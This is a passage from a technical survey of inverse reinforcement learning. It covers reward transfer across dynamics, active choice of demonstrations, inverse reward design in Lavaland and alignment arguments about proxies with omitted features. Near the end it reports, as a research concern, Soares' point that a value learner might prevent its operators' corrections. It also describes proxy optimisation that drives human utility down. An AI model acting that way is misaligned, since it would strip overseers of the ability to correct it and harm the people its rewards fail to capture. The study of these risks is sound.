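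Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by assumption and focus on estimation errors. They fix the average reward of some reference behaviour in every state, for example by setting the reward for giving a patient no treatment to zero, which singles out one reward. The usual procedure first estimates that reward from the demonstrations and then plans in the new domain, so errors in the first stage pass directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both domains together. To a first approximation, this cancels the error from solving the first domain's equations inexactly, but errors in estimating either domain's dynamics remain.

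They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and changed three things between the two domains: the clinical dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy. With 2,500 expert episodes, solving the equations jointly reduced the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the better value estimates made little difference to the treatments chosen.

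The guarantee holds only if the algorithm's candidate functions include the true solutions and the data cover the states that matter. It also depends on the choice of reference. If untreated patients suffer more in some states than in others, a reward of zero for no treatment is wrong, and the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term that uses the old dynamics. The learned reward could then fail in the new domain, as the bonus for turning left did. Hao and colleagues say they study what happens after someone has chosen the reference and do not try to resolve every ambiguity.

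### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing the friction in a laboratory or the weather in a driving simulator is easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert follows a MaxEnt policy with a known degree of randomness.

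The algorithm has two phases. In the warm-up, it goes through the available dynamics in turn and then fits the weights to all the demonstrations. In the active phase, it repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how much each available set of dynamics would reveal about each direction in the space of weights.
2. Request demonstrations under the dynamics that would add the most to what the learner already knows.
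3. Fit the weights again.

Step 1 measures information by how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. When the dynamics are deterministic, this is proportional to the variance of the features along the expert's paths. In the original lamp room, pressing adds one press and one unit of light, and the other actions add neither. The difference between presses and light is therefore always zero and has no variance, so demonstrations there can't be used to work out how to split the reward between the two. In the rewired room, the difference is 1 for pressing, −1 for pulling the cord and 0 for waiting. With the randomness of ordinary MaxEnt, the person chooses these actions 21%, 58% and 21% of the time, so the variance is about 0.66. After some demonstrations in the original room, the algorithm would select the rewired room for the next one.

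The guarantee concerns the largest loss over all the listed dynamics. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, and ignoring logarithmic factors, that loss is at most proportional to

d\* · d / (n · m).

Here d is the number of independent directions that the listed dynamics can together reveal, and d\* is a related quantity that also grows with the noise from random transitions. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The warm-up may take at most half of the rounds, and m must not be too large. For a learner that takes the dynamics in turn, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of listed dynamics in place of d. The active rule therefore has the better bound when more than d dynamics are listed.

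For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much good behaviour under those dynamics depends on reward directions that cannot be learned from any of the listed ones. More demonstrations under the listed dynamics cannot reduce this term. For example, if every room on the list has a working button that always lights the lamp, the learner will never find out whether the person wants light or enjoys pressing the button.

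Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random domains with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner chose from a list of 10 sets of deterministic dynamics and received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new sets of dynamics with random transitions. In the "even" lists, all pairs of dynamics differed to a similar degree. In the "uneven" lists, some pairs differed much more than others.

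| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments (2024) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL with one fixed set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one fixed set | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned under one set of dynamics did worse than copied actions on both kinds of list, even though the learner could represent the true reward exactly. On the even lists, most of the improvement came from having demonstrations under several dynamics, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. The choice mattered more on the uneven lists. The bound does not explain this advantage well, because d was probably larger than the length of the list, with 100 features and only 10 sets of dynamics.

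In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes on a 7 by 7 grid. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, so the learner can infer that all the reachable squares are equally good.

In both tests, the warm-up that the theorem requires made the results worse. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may naturally begin with the directions not yet covered.

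These experiments separate the effect of dynamics from that of features. The learner has one feature for each state and action, so its feature list is complete and any failure to transfer must come from the weights. Because these features are specific to individual states and actions, the experiments do not test whether a reward built from general properties would carry over to new states.

### When the expert's reward is only close to the assumed class

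Villin and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee for an expert whose reward differs slightly from the true one. The loss then has an additional term proportional to the expert's loss under the true reward, which more demonstrations cannot remove. This version covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the task, or whose actions are more random or less random than the learner assumes. However, the expert's reward must still be linear in the same features, so the result doesn't apply if the person cares about something the features leave out.

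The bounds given by Abbeel and Ng and by Haug and colleagues account for missing properties but not for new dynamics, which can increase the effect of a small omission.

The two similar lamp rooms show how. Suppose the button in the first room makes an irritating click worth −0.12, the button in the second room is silent, and the robot has no feature for noise. A press in the first room is now worth 0.88 to the person, so the robot solves

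w(press) + w(light) = 0.88 and w(press) + 0.9 w(light) = 0.9.

The learner obtains weights of −0.2 for light and 1.08 for pressing. In the rewired room, it presses the dead button and avoids the cord, so it loses a full unit of reward per step because the click was omitted from its features. The designer could not detect this problem from the first two rooms, because two weights can fit two equations exactly. A demonstration in the rewired room would contradict the learned weights.

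## A terrain absent from training, and the learning of human values

A learner that cannot tell which of several rewards is the true one can still avoid actions that some of those rewards rate very badly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this idea to protect a robot from terrain its designer had not thought of. In their example, an engineer named Alice expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot later meets lava, Alice's terrain detector has no category for it, so the detector's output is meaningless and the robot may drive in.

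Alice writes this reward by hand, whereas in IRL the robot would infer it from demonstrations. Still, like many learned rewards, hers produces good behaviour in the training domain but omits something that matters elsewhere.

### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended, and only for the domain she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training domain under the written reward, and records the feature expectations φ̃ of that behaviour. It then gives each candidate w for the true weights a probability proportional to

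P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward, and w·φ̃ is the value of the training behaviour if w is true. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, including the one she did write, using the behaviour each would produce. A candidate w therefore gains probability if Alice's reward leads to behaviour that is better, as measured by w, than the alternatives would have produced. The constant β expresses how good a designer Alice is.

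Suppose the training field has a dirt path of 6 steps and a grass path of 4, each step is worth −1, and Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt. The robot considers two possible weights for a grass cell, −2 and 0, which are added to the value of the step and which it initially considers equally likely. The dirt path is worth −6 in either case, while the grass path is worth −12 if the true weight is −2 and −4 if it is 0. For simplicity, assume that Alice could have written only one other reward, which favours the grass path, and that β = 1. She would then write the reward she did with a probability of 99.8% if the weight is −2 and 12% if it is 0. The robot therefore assigns a probability of about 89% to a weight of −2.

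Neither path crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, and every possible lava weight keeps its initial probability. The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava, even though Alice's reward in effect gives lava a weight of zero.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with MaxEnt's sum over paths, which amounts to running IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The rest of the method could therefore also work with a reward learned from real demonstrations.

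### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 and has two routes to the target.

| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Value if lava is −10 | Value if lava is 0 | Value if lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 2 | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
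| Detour | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward goes through the lava, as it would under Alice's literal reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample many reward weights and maximise the worst-case reward among them, so it takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. Levine and colleagues had suggested a similar use for the uncertainty in GPIRL but did not implement it.

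Worst-case planning, unlike ordinary planning, depends on where the zero of each feature lies. Suppose route A passes 5 units of some unfamiliar substance and route B passes 6, and each unit is worth either −1 or +1. At worst, A is worth −5 and B −6, so the robot takes A. If the designer instead measures the substance relative to route B, then A has −1 units and B has none. At worst, A is worth −1 and B 0, so the robot takes B, even though the routes are the same.

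The robot thus needs a reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the average features from the training domain worked best as the zero point, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity of their training and test maps. They also found it much more robust to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path. They think this is probably because the robot has only a limited sample of weights, and for a whole path a single sample has to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain.

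If the unfamiliar terrain were gold, worth +10 per cell, the cautious detour would lose 26 units of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

Caution also requires a safe alternative. Suppose the walker from the mud example knows that the penalties for mud and darkness add up to 5, but not how much each contributes. The shaded path, with 4 steps and two dark cells, is worth −14 at worst. The sunny path, with 6 steps and one muddy cell, is worth −11 at worst, so the cautious walker goes through the mud just as Learner 1 did. With a clean, bright path of 8 steps also available, the walker would take it and lose only 4.

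### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two conditions, the robot received ready-made terrain indicators. In the first, it had one indicator each for dirt, grass, target and lava, but lava never appeared in training. In the second, it had two sensors with three indicators each. The sensors always agreed in training, but in testing, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. This is a proxy problem, since either sensor explains the training behaviour equally well. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

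The other two conditions had no lava indicator. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot about lava. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and assigned the rewards based on its output.

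The robot using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both indicator conditions, and the pattern was essentially the same with a linear reward on raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for every method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates but don't print their values. The scale goes up to 40% of runs for the indicator conditions and 80% for the other two.

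The difference between the last two conditions is the most useful result for feature choice. Lava looks unusual in the raw numbers, even though nobody built a feature for it. The classifier has learned only to separate the three known terrains, so it assigns lava to those categories and has a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

A simpler case shows how much the method depends on the choice of features. Suppose a robot measures the brightness and temperature of the ground, and the training terrains are all equally cool. Any weight on temperature fits the training behaviour, so candidate rewards give hot lava very different values, and the robot avoids it because of that uncertainty. If the robot has no thermometer and lava is exactly as bright as dirt, every candidate reward gives lava the same value as dirt. The robot then has no uncertainty to make it cautious,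 so it drives onto the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that their method could not be expected to work if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, because probably no weighted sum of these would come close to the true reward. They also assume that the designer's mistakes are random, and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

### From omitted features to human values

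Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about a larger version of the lava problem.

1. What people value depends on many properties of the world.
2. Nobody has a list of these properties that is known to be complete.
3. A system that optimises a reward with some of them missing can push the missing ones to extreme values.
4. A powerful system could therefore do great harm with a reward that fitted everything its designers had observed.

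Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, assumes the premise about the number of properties without defending it at length. He adds the stronger assumption that values are fragile, meaning that a failure in one respect can destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. To illustrate how lists can be incomplete, he gives a 2002 example of an algorithm that was tasked with designing an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one in a simulation containing everything the researchers thought relevant, but on real hardware it used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

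To support the step to extreme values, Soares quotes Stuart Russell's 2014 remark that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The word "often" is needed because a variable with no connection to the objective can stay where it is. The system changes a variable when doing so frees something useful for the objective, as crossing flowerbeds saved charge for the delivery robot.

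In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which harm is certain. Human utility increases with every attribute of the world, and a shared limit on resources forces trade-offs between attributes. The agent's proxy reward increases with some attributes and omits at least one. Their main theorem says that optimising any such proxy eventually drives human utility below any chosen level, if two conditions hold:

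- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition, because further gains in the included attributes become worth less and less relative to the losses they cause elsewhere. If every omitted attribute is tolerable even at its minimum, the second condition fails and the damage is limited.

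Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement can first use up the spare resources, which raises those two to about 3.7 and utility to 19.5. Anyone who checked only at this stage would see an improvement. The system then takes resources from the other two attributes and ends at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1.

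According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a 2026 review by Neth praised this result but objected that it covers only proxies with missing attributes, when a proxy could instead include every attribute in a simplified form. The paper also has results for other kinds of proxy. One applies to a finite world in which people regard no state as perfect. If the proxy is allowed to give the wrong value to even one state, at least one proxy that meets this condition is catastrophic. In the paper's railway example, a controller can set two switches in four ways, one of which makes two trains collide. If the proxy is right about the other three settings but rates the collision highest, the controller will cause the collision once it optimises hard enough.

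This theorem proves that a catastrophic proxy exists among those that pass the test, but it gives no probability that training will produce one. A learner whose errors were small and scattered might never do so. The argument as a whole also calls for caution, because it assumes that the system optimises strongly, the omitted properties compete with the included ones, and nobody intervenes in time.

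### Errors in the model of the person

Even with a complete list of features, IRL cannot learn values from behaviour without a model of how people choose. People forget things, hold false beliefs and put off tasks they care about. A learner that assumes people choose consistently and rationally will conclude from a month of delay that the person hardly wants the task done.

Long-term plans cause a subtler error. Suppose someone attends a dull evening class 49 times and sits an exam on the 50th evening. A learner that infers the person enjoys classes predicts 49 of the 50 evenings correctly. Another learner correctly attributes the behaviour to the exam, but misestimates how much preparation it takes and gets two evenings wrong. The mistaken explanation is more accurate, at 98% against 96%, but in a new domain where the person has already passed the exam, it would lead an assistant to book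 more classes.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the wrong reward predicts behaviour on ordinary evenings so well. *Fragility of Value* cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an irrational agent. Bobu and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when people lowered a cup gradually and the robot treated this as noise.

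### What two research agendas say about features and new domains

The agendas published in this period connect features to transfer only indirectly. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) calls for research on how learned versions of human concepts generalise, or fail to, in "radically new contexts". It separately says that IRL may be a viable way for a system to acquire values. Neither passage discusses the features from which IRL builds a reward.

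Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues come closer in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their doubt about IRL itself is that its methods may not scale safely, because they wrongly assume that people optimise a reward. They discuss features under a separate heading, on detecting ambiguity in training data. There they report a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise bugs on microscope slides. The slides for different bugs came from different days, and the classifier had learned to tell the days apart by the size of the air bubbles.

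As in the thermometer problem, a classifier that tracks its uncertainty could detect that its data do not separate bugs from bubbles only if it represents both. Taylor and colleagues write that "the trick is having the right variables", and they call this quite difficult in practice.

Soares thinks a safe value learner must not only separate the variables it already has but also find new dimensions that plausibly matter and on which it has no data, then ask its operators about them. He calls this an open problem and notes that the order of the questions matters. A system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and only ask whether happy-looking figures need brains long after its operators have lost interest.

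### Replies to the argument

One reply is that designers no longer have to list the properties, because large networks learn representations that may already contain them. The raw-number condition in Lavaland gives this some support, since the robot could avoid lava without a lava feature. So does the 2025 work on Masked IRL, in which Hwang and colleagues used a language model's general knowledge to pick out the relevant parts of a robot's state. But that model could choose only among the inputs it was given, and even if a representation contains a property, the reward may not depend on it. In Tien and colleagues' tests, reward networks relied on proxies even when the correct inputs were available. Training can also discard a distinction that the raw data contained, as it did with the classifier in Lavaland.

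Another reply is that people can keep correcting a system after deployment, so its first reward need not be complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in which the human, at regular intervals, gives the system a new proxy made of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. Their advantage shrinks as they rise and the other two attributes fall. The human can stop the system when all four are nearly level, at a utility close to 20 instead of 14.1.

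The proof assumes that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the human's corrections. Without the first assumption, switching the system off immediately gives the best guarantee. The human must also be able to judge what matters most at each moment, including attributes missing from the current proxy.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a little feedback from the new domain can help a lot. In Gui, Doshi and Banerjee's test on a simulated two-legged runner, part of a single expert path raised performance from near-total failure to near-expert level. But feedback comes too late for a robot that has already entered lava. Soares adds that a system might prevent corrections if it predicts that they will lower its rating of outcomes it now rates highly, so its designers would have to make it accept correction.

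The remaining reply is that an uncertain system can ask before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with misspecified rewards. By asking, a system can learn to tell lava from gold instead of cautiously avoiding both. Villin and colleagues' 2026 algorithm similarly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would be most informative about the reward. Taylor and colleagues describe a stricter scheme in which a learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its data, acts only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions, but one condition is that its initial hypotheses include a correct one. If the learner has no thermometer, all its hypotheses can classify lava as dirt, and it will not ask.
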